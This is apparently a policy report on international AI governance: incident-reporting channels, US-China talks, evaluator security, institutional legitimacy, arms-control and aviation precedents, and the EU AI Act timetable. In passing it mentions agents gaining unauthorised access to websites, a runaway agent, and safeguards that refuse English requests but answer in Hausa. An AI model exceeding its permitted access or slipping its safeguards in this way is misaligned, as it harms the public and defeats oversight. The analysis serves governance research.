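Reporting deadlines usually run from when the developer finds out about an incident. A company that barely monitors its agents will find out late, or never, and may appear to have a better record than a careful competitor that reports ten incidents a year. To avoid rewarding carelessness, regulators would have to require monitoring as well, and perhaps count the deadline from when a competent developer should have noticed.

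### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a step towards this kind of exchange in September 2026, when their leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Earlier that month, the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who wonders what will count as an incident and "who sits at each end".

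Whether a case like Medicare belongs on the line depends on the first answer. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed by VOA, expects one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the Medicare case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would probably exclude it. Triolo adds that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other. That order makes sense because officials cannot pass on what their own companies have not told them.

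Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, asks for both information exchange and a modest form of enforcement. It argues that the Chinese and US governments should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and how to deal with a failure to notify. It also points out that without reports, nobody accumulates the cases needed to learn how the risks are changing.

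The next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming three days before that date. It is not yet clear from public reports whether the officials met as planned.

Their leaders met in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So the two presidents apparently accepted a limit on military AI before their officials had publicly defined an incident. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the limit, so either side would find it difficult to point to a breach.

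A channel like this has two jobs. The first is to help in a crisis, when a president may have minutes to persuade the other side that a runaway agent is not a deliberate attack. A telephone line between political leaders can do that. The second is to help people learn from the incident, which takes weeks, a lot of technical detail, and engineers who know one another's methods. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need to be in the habit of talking before the first emergency.

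That habit is fragile. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A government could also suspend an AI line just when tension made it most useful. But the Shenzhen meeting went ahead within days of new American restrictions on chips, which gives some reason for optimism. Governments would also be less tempted to suspend routine exchanges between technical staff as a political gesture, because few people would notice.

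### One evaluator for every laboratory

A body that tests every frontier model before release would be an attractive target for spies. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, makes this point with Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations about an American regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers. They write that FINRA's inspections have never produced a national security asset, whereas an AI evaluator's findings soon would.

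Suppose, for illustration, that spies have a 5 percent chance each year of penetrating any one evaluator. If one evaluator works with all five leading laboratories, spies have a 5 percent chance each year of getting all five laboratories' secrets. If each laboratory has its own evaluator and the break-ins are independent, the yearly chance that spies get at least one laboratory's secrets rises to about 23 percent, but the chance that they get all five in the same year falls to about one in three million. The average number of laboratories exposed each year is the same in both cases.

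Separate evaluators are therefore attractive if the worst outcome is someone obtaining everything at once. The illustration somewhat overstates their advantage, because they might all use the same vulnerable software, and a central body could afford better security. Separate evaluators would also compete for staff. Nguyen and his colleagues consider people who can test frontier models properly to be the scarcest resource, and most of them already work for the companies.

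National AI evaluators could adopt the same compromise as the Egmont Group, which has no central store of the world's suspicious transaction reports. Each financial intelligence unit keeps its own reports and answers specific questions from other units, so a spy who broke into the Lisbon unit would find only Portuguese reports and whatever other countries had sent there. Evaluators could keep their detailed results at home and send abroad only what a recipient needed. They could also test models on the developer's computers, so that a thief who broke into the evaluator's systems would find test results and perhaps some passwords, but no model weights.

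More secrecy would make the evaluator less useful to other countries. Nguyen and his colleagues warn that a badly designed body could turn into an offshoot of the intelligence services, while one that avoided national security matters might leave the United States to learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary. If the US government classified the details of a failed test, the Australian government might still receive the result. It would then have to decide whether to keep an American model out of Australian hospitals based on a result its own evaluators could not check.

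## How does an international body gain legitimacy, and does enforcing early help or hurt?

If the Australian government keeps an American model out of hospitals because of a test result it cannot check, it is accepting the evaluator's right to decide. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, would say the government has a "content-independent" reason to comply, like a club member who follows a rule because she agreed to follow the club's rules, whether or not she thinks that particular rule is good. An AI body will need a lot of this acceptance because much of its evidence will be secret.

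A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the descriptive sense if people widely believe that it has that right. It can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. An AI body could test models scrupulously while officials in Beijing dismissed it as an American front, or it could be widely trusted while its evaluators secretly favored their sponsors' models.

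Buchanan and Keohane define ruling as issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching costs to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. A body that only publishes test methods hardly rules in this sense, so governments can accept it without conceding much. They concede a good deal more when they accept a body that can impose sanctions.

### What would give an AI body the right to rule?

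Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of governments is not enough to make an international body legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, while weak democracies often cannot refuse to join without serious harm. A small country that stays out of the World Trade Organization, for instance, suffers heavily for it. Buchanan and Keohane also reject the idea that such a body must be a global democracy, because there is no global public that could run one.

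They do presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but they don't give each democracy a veto. If a democracy were fighting an unjust war, its opposition would do little to discredit a body set up to stop such wars. The United States opposed a global AI regulator at the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). On this standard, American opposition alone would not make a regulator illegitimate, though opposition from several democracies would be more serious. Lefkowitz's *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) similarly allows an international institution some legitimacy for the good it does, even if it is undemocratic and the agreement behind it was not free and fair.

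Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria instead:

- Minimal moral acceptability. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. An AI body would fail if governments regularly used its incident reports to find and jail dissidents.
- Comparative benefit. It must provide something that people could not get otherwise, and no feasible alternative should do much better. A central evaluator would have trouble here if a network of national ones could do the same tests more safely.
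- Institutional integrity. Its conduct must not differ grossly from its stated procedures and goals. In the 1990s, the political scientist Randall Stone found, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

The more of these criteria an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. None of them requires a body to wait before it enforces. Comparative benefit can favour early penalties if harm would continue without them. Early enforcement does put one criterion, integrity, at risk, because a body that promises fair penalties before it has reliable tests will soon break its own rules.

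Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an institution meets the three criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest looking at how open it is, since outsiders can more easily notice that officials are refusing to release information than discover what they are hiding. An AI body would have unusually good excuses for refusing, because some prompts and vulnerabilities would help an attacker. It could withhold only those and still publish its test procedures, false-alarm rates and reasons for each penalty.

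They also want outsiders to be able to challenge whom the institution answers to. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. An AI evaluator that depended on five developers for its budget could be just as accountable to the wrong people.

### What makes people believe in it?

The political scientists Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn trace beliefs about an international organisation's legitimacy to its authority, procedures and performance, and to what supporters and critics argue about them. For an AI body, it helps to split procedures into who takes part and how they decide. Kenyan officials, for example, might ask whether Kenya has a seat, whether a developer can appeal, and whether the evaluators caught a dangerous model before it did damage.

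Most people know little about how international organisations work, so they rely heavily on what others tell them. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020) started from this idea in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, where they tested messages from political elites on almost 10,000 residents of three countries. A government would send such messages if an international AI body fined its leading AI company.

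*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports the most useful experiment on this question. In late 2016 the polling company YouGov surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Treatment groups of around 820 people each read a short favourable description of an organisation, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group rated it without reading anything. The researchers ran the experiment three times, for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

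| What the description praised | Type of quality | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Democratic performance | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | Technocratic procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Democratic procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Fair performance | 0.383 |
| Solving the problem | Technocratic performance | 0.368 |
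| An equal say for members | Fair procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. A rise of 0.5 is equivalent to half the respondents moving up by one point, which is a lot for one short description. The largest effect about equals the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN Security Council and in the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues expect real-world effects to be larger, because people encounter real institutions repeatedly.

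An equal say had the smallest effect, but the ranking may not mean much. "Equal say" could have been less believable to anyone who has heard of the Security Council's vetoes. Everyone in the treatment groups also read something positive, while the control group read nothing, so part of each effect might come from hearing praise of any kind. Dellmuth and colleagues point out, however, that the same kinds of praise had no significant effect on confidence in the UN's climate work.

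The results differed considerably between organisations. Five of the six descriptions significantly raised confidence in the IMF, but only the two democratic ones did so for the UN's work on conflict. One explanation is that people expect more from organisations with more authority. The IMF has a great deal of authority, while the UN climate convention has very little. If this explanation is right, an AI body that acquired sanctions would face questions that people did not ask when it was giving advice. But three cases are too few to establish this. The results may also differ because people know less about the IMF and so respond more to new information about it, or because governments had signed the Paris climate agreement less than a year before the survey.

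A second experiment suggests that the public does not especially fear strong international bodies. In Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera describe a 2019 survey of 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between versions of the UN that differed in up to nine features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The least popular proposal in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on members that voluntarily accept them. An AI body that begins with purely voluntary standards may therefore appeal more to governments than to their citizens.

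A binding decision does not itself impose a penalty, and people are more supportive of authority that their own country controls. *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022), the academic article on the survey, reports that preferences vary with whether the respondent's country would gain or lose influence. Chinese, Russian and American respondents tended to support their own governments' vetoes.

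Both experiments measure how people react to a description of an institution at a single moment, so they don't test change over time, which "build first, enforce later" depends on. To test the order, researchers could describe the same AI body to two groups, giving it the same powers in its sixth year. One group would learn that it had only advised for the first five years, and the other that it had imposed penalties from the start. Both groups would then read about a fine and say whether they accepted it. A better study would follow the same people while a real organisation acquired new powers.

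A study of how early enforcement affects legitimacy would also need to survey officials, since they decide whether to apply a penalty. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021) surveyed 860 members of the elite about three existing organisations between 2017 and 2019, in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*. The survey covers the right kind of audience but doesn't show how they would react if an advisory body began imposing penalties. Scholars have also studied where legitimacy comes from much more than whether it makes governments comply.

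### Does acceptance come before penalties or from them?

Suppose an AI body spends five years publishing good tests and handling incident reports discreetly, and then fines a large developer. One view is that the developer's government will object but accept the fine, because it has learned that the evaluators are competent and listen to both sides. Another is that, after five years of only giving advice, everyone will have concluded that the body never acts against powerful interests, and it will earn respect only when it does.

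The survey results partly support the first account, because people had more confidence in organisations they believed to be efficient, open and effective. The FATF's history also partly fits it. A shared method of assessment eased the small financial centres' objections to the FATF's first list, but the list had already got results by then, whether or not places such as Nauru thought the FATF had a right to rule. Legitimacy would matter more to an AI body, which could not rely on banks to apply pressure as the FATF did.

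Several organisations have lost standing because they seemed to spare the powerful, as the rival account would predict. Dellmuth and colleagues mention the International Criminal Court, which many African governments regard as less legitimate because they think it treats African leaders more harshly than others. They also cite the political scientist Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose public standing when major states have a special say. A body can also lose credibility without imposing penalties. The UN Commission on Human Rights could criticise governments but not fine them, and it lost credibility because its members included notorious abusers such as Libya, which chaired it in 2003.

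However, even if a body loses acceptance by sparing the powerful, it may not gain acceptance by punishing them, because powerful states can leave. In 2021 countries agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, which would have cost some very large American technology companies money. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office, and the effort unravelled, according to an October 2026 article in IPS Journal. An AI body that fined an American developer in its first year might impress many other governments but lose the United States, whose companies it would most need to test.

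Impartial evaluators can also end up with a record that looks biased. Suppose developers in powerful countries commit ten breaches, and developers in weaker countries also commit ten. The weaker countries need foreign chips, so their governments let the evaluators in, and the evaluators can prove eight of the breaches there. The powerful governments classify the evidence, so the evaluators can prove only two breaches in those countries. If the evaluators penalise every breach they can prove, developers in the weaker countries receive four times as many penalties for the same number of breaches, even though the evaluators favoured nobody. To observers in Nairobi or Jakarta, this would look much like the bias that the International Criminal Court is accused of.

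Penalizing breaches that can only be detected with good access is therefore likely to damage the body's standing if it starts early, even if its staff are honest. One remedy is to treat refusing access as a breach, so that a powerful government's secrecy counts against it. Another is to begin with failures that nobody can dispute, as the FATF did when it acted against two of its own members, Turkey and Austria. Neither was a great power, so those cases don't show that the method would work on the United States or China.

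More direct evidence supports the first account, but the second describes a more likely way for an AI body to fail. Evaluators can improve a poor test in a year or two, but they would find it much harder to lose a reputation for sparing the United States and China.

### When an adviser starts to punish

An international body that starts as an adviser should keep some of its legitimacy when it begins to enforce. A government that has relied on the body's tests for five years has seen how often they were right, so it has some reason to trust a penalty based on the same tests.

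A government can ignore advice it dislikes, so it has little reason to attack the adviser. Its quiet acceptance may be weak evidence of how it would respond to a fine. Survey respondents who report "confidence" in an organisation might mean that they trust it to tell the truth, and still object to its punishing anyone. A developer facing a penalty will ask to see the evidence, question the assessors' independence and demand an appeal. The body needs to prepare for these demands before its first case, because designing an appeal procedure during a dispute would look like favouring one side.

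Enforcement power could also weaken the competence that earned the body its trust. Developers may show evaluators less once a bad result can shut them out of a market, much as American pilots held back reports from the FAA. An AI body could have one office collect reports and another impose penalties, as American aviation did. For test results, this separation would be less convincing if a failed test automatically led to a penalty, because the developer would then have a strong reason to attack the testers.

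The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already faces a mild form of this problem. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that the General Assembly set it up in August 2025 together with a global forum. The panel can only advise, much like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose legitimacy some researchers attribute mainly to its scientific expertise.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the panel's two co-chairs, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI companies admit the risk of catastrophe, and he called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A licence is a condition of market access, so he was asking for enforcement while serving as an adviser. If governments later ask the panel whether the evidence justifies licensing, opponents can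 say that one co-chair had already made up his mind. But Bengio considers the dangers "real and imminent", and it would be odd for a scientist who believes that to describe them and then decline to say what he would do. The panel could limit the damage by keeping its members' policy views out of its assessments and publishing any disagreement about the evidence.

### Who was heard in Geneva and New York

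The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created, first met in Geneva in July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which Finlay wrote with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries attended, along with companies and civil society groups. The scientific panel presented its first assessment there. But Finlay and Bogantes Zamora write that scientists and diplomats still work separately, and they want a formal channel between the two groups before next May. They also want a trust fund, like the IPCC's, to pay for governments and researchers who could not otherwise attend.

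Broader participation can improve the body's work as well as its reputation. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026), a commentary from Geneva, warns that evaluation methods developed in a handful of countries do not always capture how systems perform elsewhere. For example, an evaluator who tests a model's safeguards only in English might not notice that the model answers requests in Hausa that it refuses in English. A Nigerian colleague would be more likely to ask for a test in Hausa. The commentary recommends starting now on common incident reports and shared test methods, because political agreement will be slow.

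The Dialogue in Geneva does not show whether 170 countries would stay in a body with enforcement powers. Admitting every country is easy when the discussion imposes no obligations. If the Dialogue could close markets, governments would care far more about who had a vote because, as Fearon argues, they bargain harder over terms that will last.

The Security Council has real powers but far fewer participants. The outside speakers at its September meeting included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The article in IPS Journal criticizes the meeting because Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry and, apart from the representatives of member countries, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke, nor did any woman. The Council could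 have included a woman by inviting Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the scientific panel with Bengio.

The companies had a good claim to take part, since they know the most about the systems. They also asked for more international oversight than their own government wanted. Amodei called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents. White House adviser Michael Kratsios preferred that countries build their own expertise and share best practices. Still, a diplomat from a country with no frontier developer could reasonably wonder why the companies played such a large part in discussing their own supervision.

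A wider list of speakers would also have raised different problems. In the Council's debate a year earlier, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary technology regulations. Governments without these regulations need help building a regulator before anyone can fairly penalise them for lacking one.

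The Council could not enforce AI rules evenly, because the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto any binding measure against themselves. The day before the meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The Council would struggle to earn acceptance if a body can do so only by acting against powerful states.

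The IPS Journal article, written by a former OECD chief of staff and G20 negotiator, argues for starting with what a new body has to do rather than getting stuck on procedure. Governments created the International Energy Agency and the FATF quickly on that basis. This approach is slightly at odds with the complaint about who was heard, because consulting more people takes time. But the article also proposes two procedures that would address the problem of the powerful more directly.

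The first is approval by consensus minus one. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, a technical body prepares an assessment of each country, and the other members can adopt it even if that country objects. This stops a government from blocking its own bad report alone. But the government would need only one ally to block the report, and a country that supplies half the world with chips or models should find one easily.

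The second is functional equivalence, which lets countries use different legal methods if the results are comparable. One government might license developers before they release a model, while another might inspect them afterwards and make them pay for any harm. Both could join without rewriting their legal systems. But somebody would have to decide whether the results were comparable, and FATF assessors have found results much harder to judge than laws. A generous verdict on a powerful member would look suspicious, especially once access to markets depended on it.

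Each member country would also need a suitable official to send as its delegate. The Basel Committee, where national banking supervisors agree on common rules, works because its members do roughly the same job at home. According to the IPS Journal article, few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or sanction companies. A delegate could therefore vote for a penalty that nobody in their own government could carry out.

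## How have other regimes moved from building capacity to enforcing rules?

Governments have varied the order in which they ban an activity, learn to detect it and punish violators. The five regimes in the table differ too much in their stakes and members to show which order is best, but their failures are useful because they happened at different stages.

| Regime | When the rule took effect | When outsiders could check it | First available penalty |
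|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | No agreed procedure | Complaint to the UN Security Council, from 1975 |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Not yet | Monitoring stations from about 2000 | None until the treaty takes effect |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | Members' own reports from the start | Ban on imports from non-members, from 1990 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1970, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Declared sites from the 1970s, wider access from 1997 | Report to the Security Council; first finding of a breach in 1991 |
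| Aviation | 1947 | US assessments from 1992, ICAO audits from 1999 | Limits on flights to the United States, from 1992 |

### Biological weapons and nuclear tests

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. About a year later it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that hid much of the largest biological weapons programme ever built. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant, but no inspector had a right to visit, and a formal complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

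Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose government and company secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to end the talks. The long wait to set up inspections had probably made agreement harder, because by then a large biotechnology industry had secrets to protect, as frontier AI developers already do.

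Supporters of a ban on nuclear tests put far more effort into detection. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and its preparatory organisation in Vienna has since built most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. The stations monitor tremors, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. When North Korea tested a device of less than a kiloton in October 2006, more than 20 seismic stations detected it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon.

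The treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors when governments negotiated it, and nine are missing, including the United States, China and India. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Some of the American senators who rejected the treaty in 1999 argued that nobody could reliably detect small tests. The network has since improved greatly, which answered that objection, but the Senate has not voted again.

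Other bodies can still use the network's data. The Security Council used its own powers to impose sanctions after all six of North Korea's tests. North Korea had announced those tests, however, so the Council hardly needed the network to detect them. A harder case came in 2019, when the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had probably conducted very small tests. If the treaty had been in force, inspectors could have asked to visit the site.

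### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to put pressure on non-members before it could reliably check whether its own members were complying. From January 1990, a year after it took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, unless those countries could show that they met the same limits. Customs officers mostly needed a list of members to apply the ban, so it could begin while many members still could not report how much they consumed.

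Trade pressure was not enough to bring in the largest developing countries. China and India used very little of the chemicals per person, expected to make many more refrigerators, and objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In June 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

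Russia was the most serious test of compliance. Although the regime worked well, it needed about five years, a trade restriction and a subsidy to deal with this one powerful member. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not meet the deadline for giving up CFCs. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied international aid to progress reports. Russia objected, but it closed its CFC plants by the end of 2000, after the World Bank had organised payments for the closure.

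AI would be harder to regulate than CFCs in at least one respect. The companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes, and some stood to profit from the change, but a developer that gives up a dangerous model may have nothing comparable to sell.

### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The IAEA had inspectors and the power to report breaches long before it could find a hidden weapons programme. Iraq accepted inspections in the early 1970s. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and checked the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile Iraq was working on uranium enrichment elsewhere, including in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA learned the scale of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

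The IAEA's board then expanded the agency's inspection powers. In 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to request special inspections of undeclared sites. The following year it demanded one in North Korea, and when North Korea refused, the board reported the country to the Security Council. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information, short-notice access to more places and the right to take environmental samples, such as wall swabs that can reveal undeclared uranium.

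More than 140 countries have accepted the Additional Protocol, but accepting it is voluntary, and a government with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. An AI evaluator that tested only the models it received could overlook others, as the IAEA overlooked undeclared nuclear work in Iraq. A developer could submit one model and keep a more capable one for its own researchers. Evaluators could miss this for years while correctly reporting that every model they had tested was safe.

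### Airline regulators

ICAO's members had shared safety standards from the 1940s, but for nearly half a century nobody systematically checked whether governments applied them. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. After this and other accidents involving foreign airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration began assessing in 1992 whether other countries' regulators met ICAO's standards. If a regulator falls short, that country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

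ICAO took longer to move from building capacity to enforcing rules. According to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, its assembly recognised in 1992 that some members might struggle to oversee their airlines and asked others to help with money and expertise. Voluntary reviews began in 1996, and mandatory audits replaced them in January 1999. The aviation journalist Warwick described the mandatory audits as ICAO's first "enforcement" powers. Auditors at first examined only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and later added air traffic services, accident investigation and aerodromes.

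Publication also came gradually. According to FlightGlobal, ICAO gave a country its audit report, returned to check whether it had fixed the problems, and could publish the report if it had not. In 2006 the heads of the national regulators agreed to publish audit results routinely on ICAO's public website. By then, governments had had seven years to get used to mandatory audits.

The American assessments still have a more direct effect on airlines. The FAA downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not expand their US routes until the agency restored it in September 2023, The Express Tribune reports. Even with that incentive, Mexico took more than two years to regain the rating.

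As with the FATF's first list, a powerful country's control over access came before a shared evaluation. The American assessments may have hastened ICAO's mandatory audits, because foreign regulators who disliked American inspectors had some reason to prefer ICAO's. But the FAA was applying standards other countries had already accepted, while a government that wanted to assess foreign AI regulators today would have to write much of the standard itself. *Global Governance* (Microsoft, 2024) adds that formal treaty commitments were easier to obtain near the end of the Second World War, when governments founded ICAO, than they are now.

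### A law that arrives in stages

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. In July 2026, legislators changed the later stages through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models |
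| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

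The EU AI Act's duties bound providers of general-purpose models for a year before the Commission could fine them. Providers could use that year to settle disagreements with the Commission's AI Office about what the duties meant. The Commission can now impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to show whether the year of preparation made enforcement fairer or only delayed it.

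The high-risk duties were to come with technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has requested and approved, can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. It may comply in another way, but then it has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator. Companies were still waiting for these standards when the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

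### Did late standards cause the postponement?

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes much of the delay in starting the duties to late standards and guidance, and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. It argues that starting the duties on time would have raised costs too much to be justified.

The standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the law they were meant to support was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. The committee's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give several reasons for the delay: nobody had written standards of this kind before, participants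 from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The Commission set a new deadline of August 2026, the month when most high-risk duties were to start.

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for the standards, then tried to save time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well, and leave comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reported complaints that this would weaken consensus, and some of the drafters expected it to harm the work. The bodies announced the first standard on 30 July 2026, three days after the postponement took effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management, which is only one of the things a provider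 of high-risk systems needs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission also has to review a published standard before companies get the legal benefit of following it.

The length of the main delay also fits this explanation, because it restored almost exactly the preparation time that companies had lost. The original timetable gave them 16 months between the standards' deadline in April 2025 and the start of the duties in August 2026. The new one also gives them 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. This may be a coincidence, and some of the standards will miss the August 2026 deadline anyway.

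Still, late standards did not make a postponement inevitable. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own common specifications when standards are missing, but the Commission had not done so. Legislators also imposed some rules without a standard. The same law that delayed the high-risk duties added the bans on intimate images and child abuse material, which start about four months after the law took effect. Providers will need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against producing such material, although no harmonised standard defines those words.

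Politics also affected the AI Act's timetable. On 4 July 2025 a Commission spokesman insisted that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission had not yet published the code of practice for general-purpose models, and the duties for those models were due to begin in four weeks. It published the code six days later, and the duties began on time. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The delay to the standards had been public since April, so it cannot fully explain why the Commission changed its position between July and November.

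Several governments had meanwhile been asking for a delay. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Poland had drafted proposals to postpone the AI Act's deadlines, as the EU had already done for rules on companies' sustainability duties. Denmark's digital minister wanted a pause because companies lacked standards and she wanted simpler laws, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, observed that the prospect of delay had given opponents of the rules a chance to lobby for other changes. The Commission presented its proposal as part of a wider campaign to simplify regulation and estimated savings of roughly €300 million to €430 million.

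The original date probably became hard to defend mainly because the standards were late, which also gave governments that already wanted a lighter law a respectable argument for one. If the standards had been ready in April 2025, pressure to simplify the law might still have led to some changes, but a 16-month postponement would have been much harder for legislators to justify. The slow appointment of national authorities could have caused a shorter delay by itself.

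### Fixed dates and readiness tests

A fixed date helps because the people who want a delay have to act. To postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, the Commission had to propose a new law and win the support of the Parliament and a large majority of governments, so no single government could have postponed them alone. The negotiators nearly ran out of time. Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that negotiations stalled in late April 2026 after 12 hours, mainly over the overlap with rules for particular products.

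But reopening a law to change its dates can lead to changes that weaken other parts of it. Legislators also moved AI in machinery out of the act's direct high-risk requirements and weakened the duty on companies to train their staff. The delay also has a lasting effect on products, because most high-risk systems on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the duties unless their designs change significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to put such systems on the market. A similar exemption would matter less for a frontier model that its developer replaces within a year, provided that each new model counted as a significant change.

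The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed combining fixed dates with a measure of readiness. The duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or guidance existed, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would have started in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The final law keeps only the fixed dates. Companies gained certainty, but if adequate standards or guidance are ready in January 2027, the duties for systems such as hiring software will start that December rather than in July.

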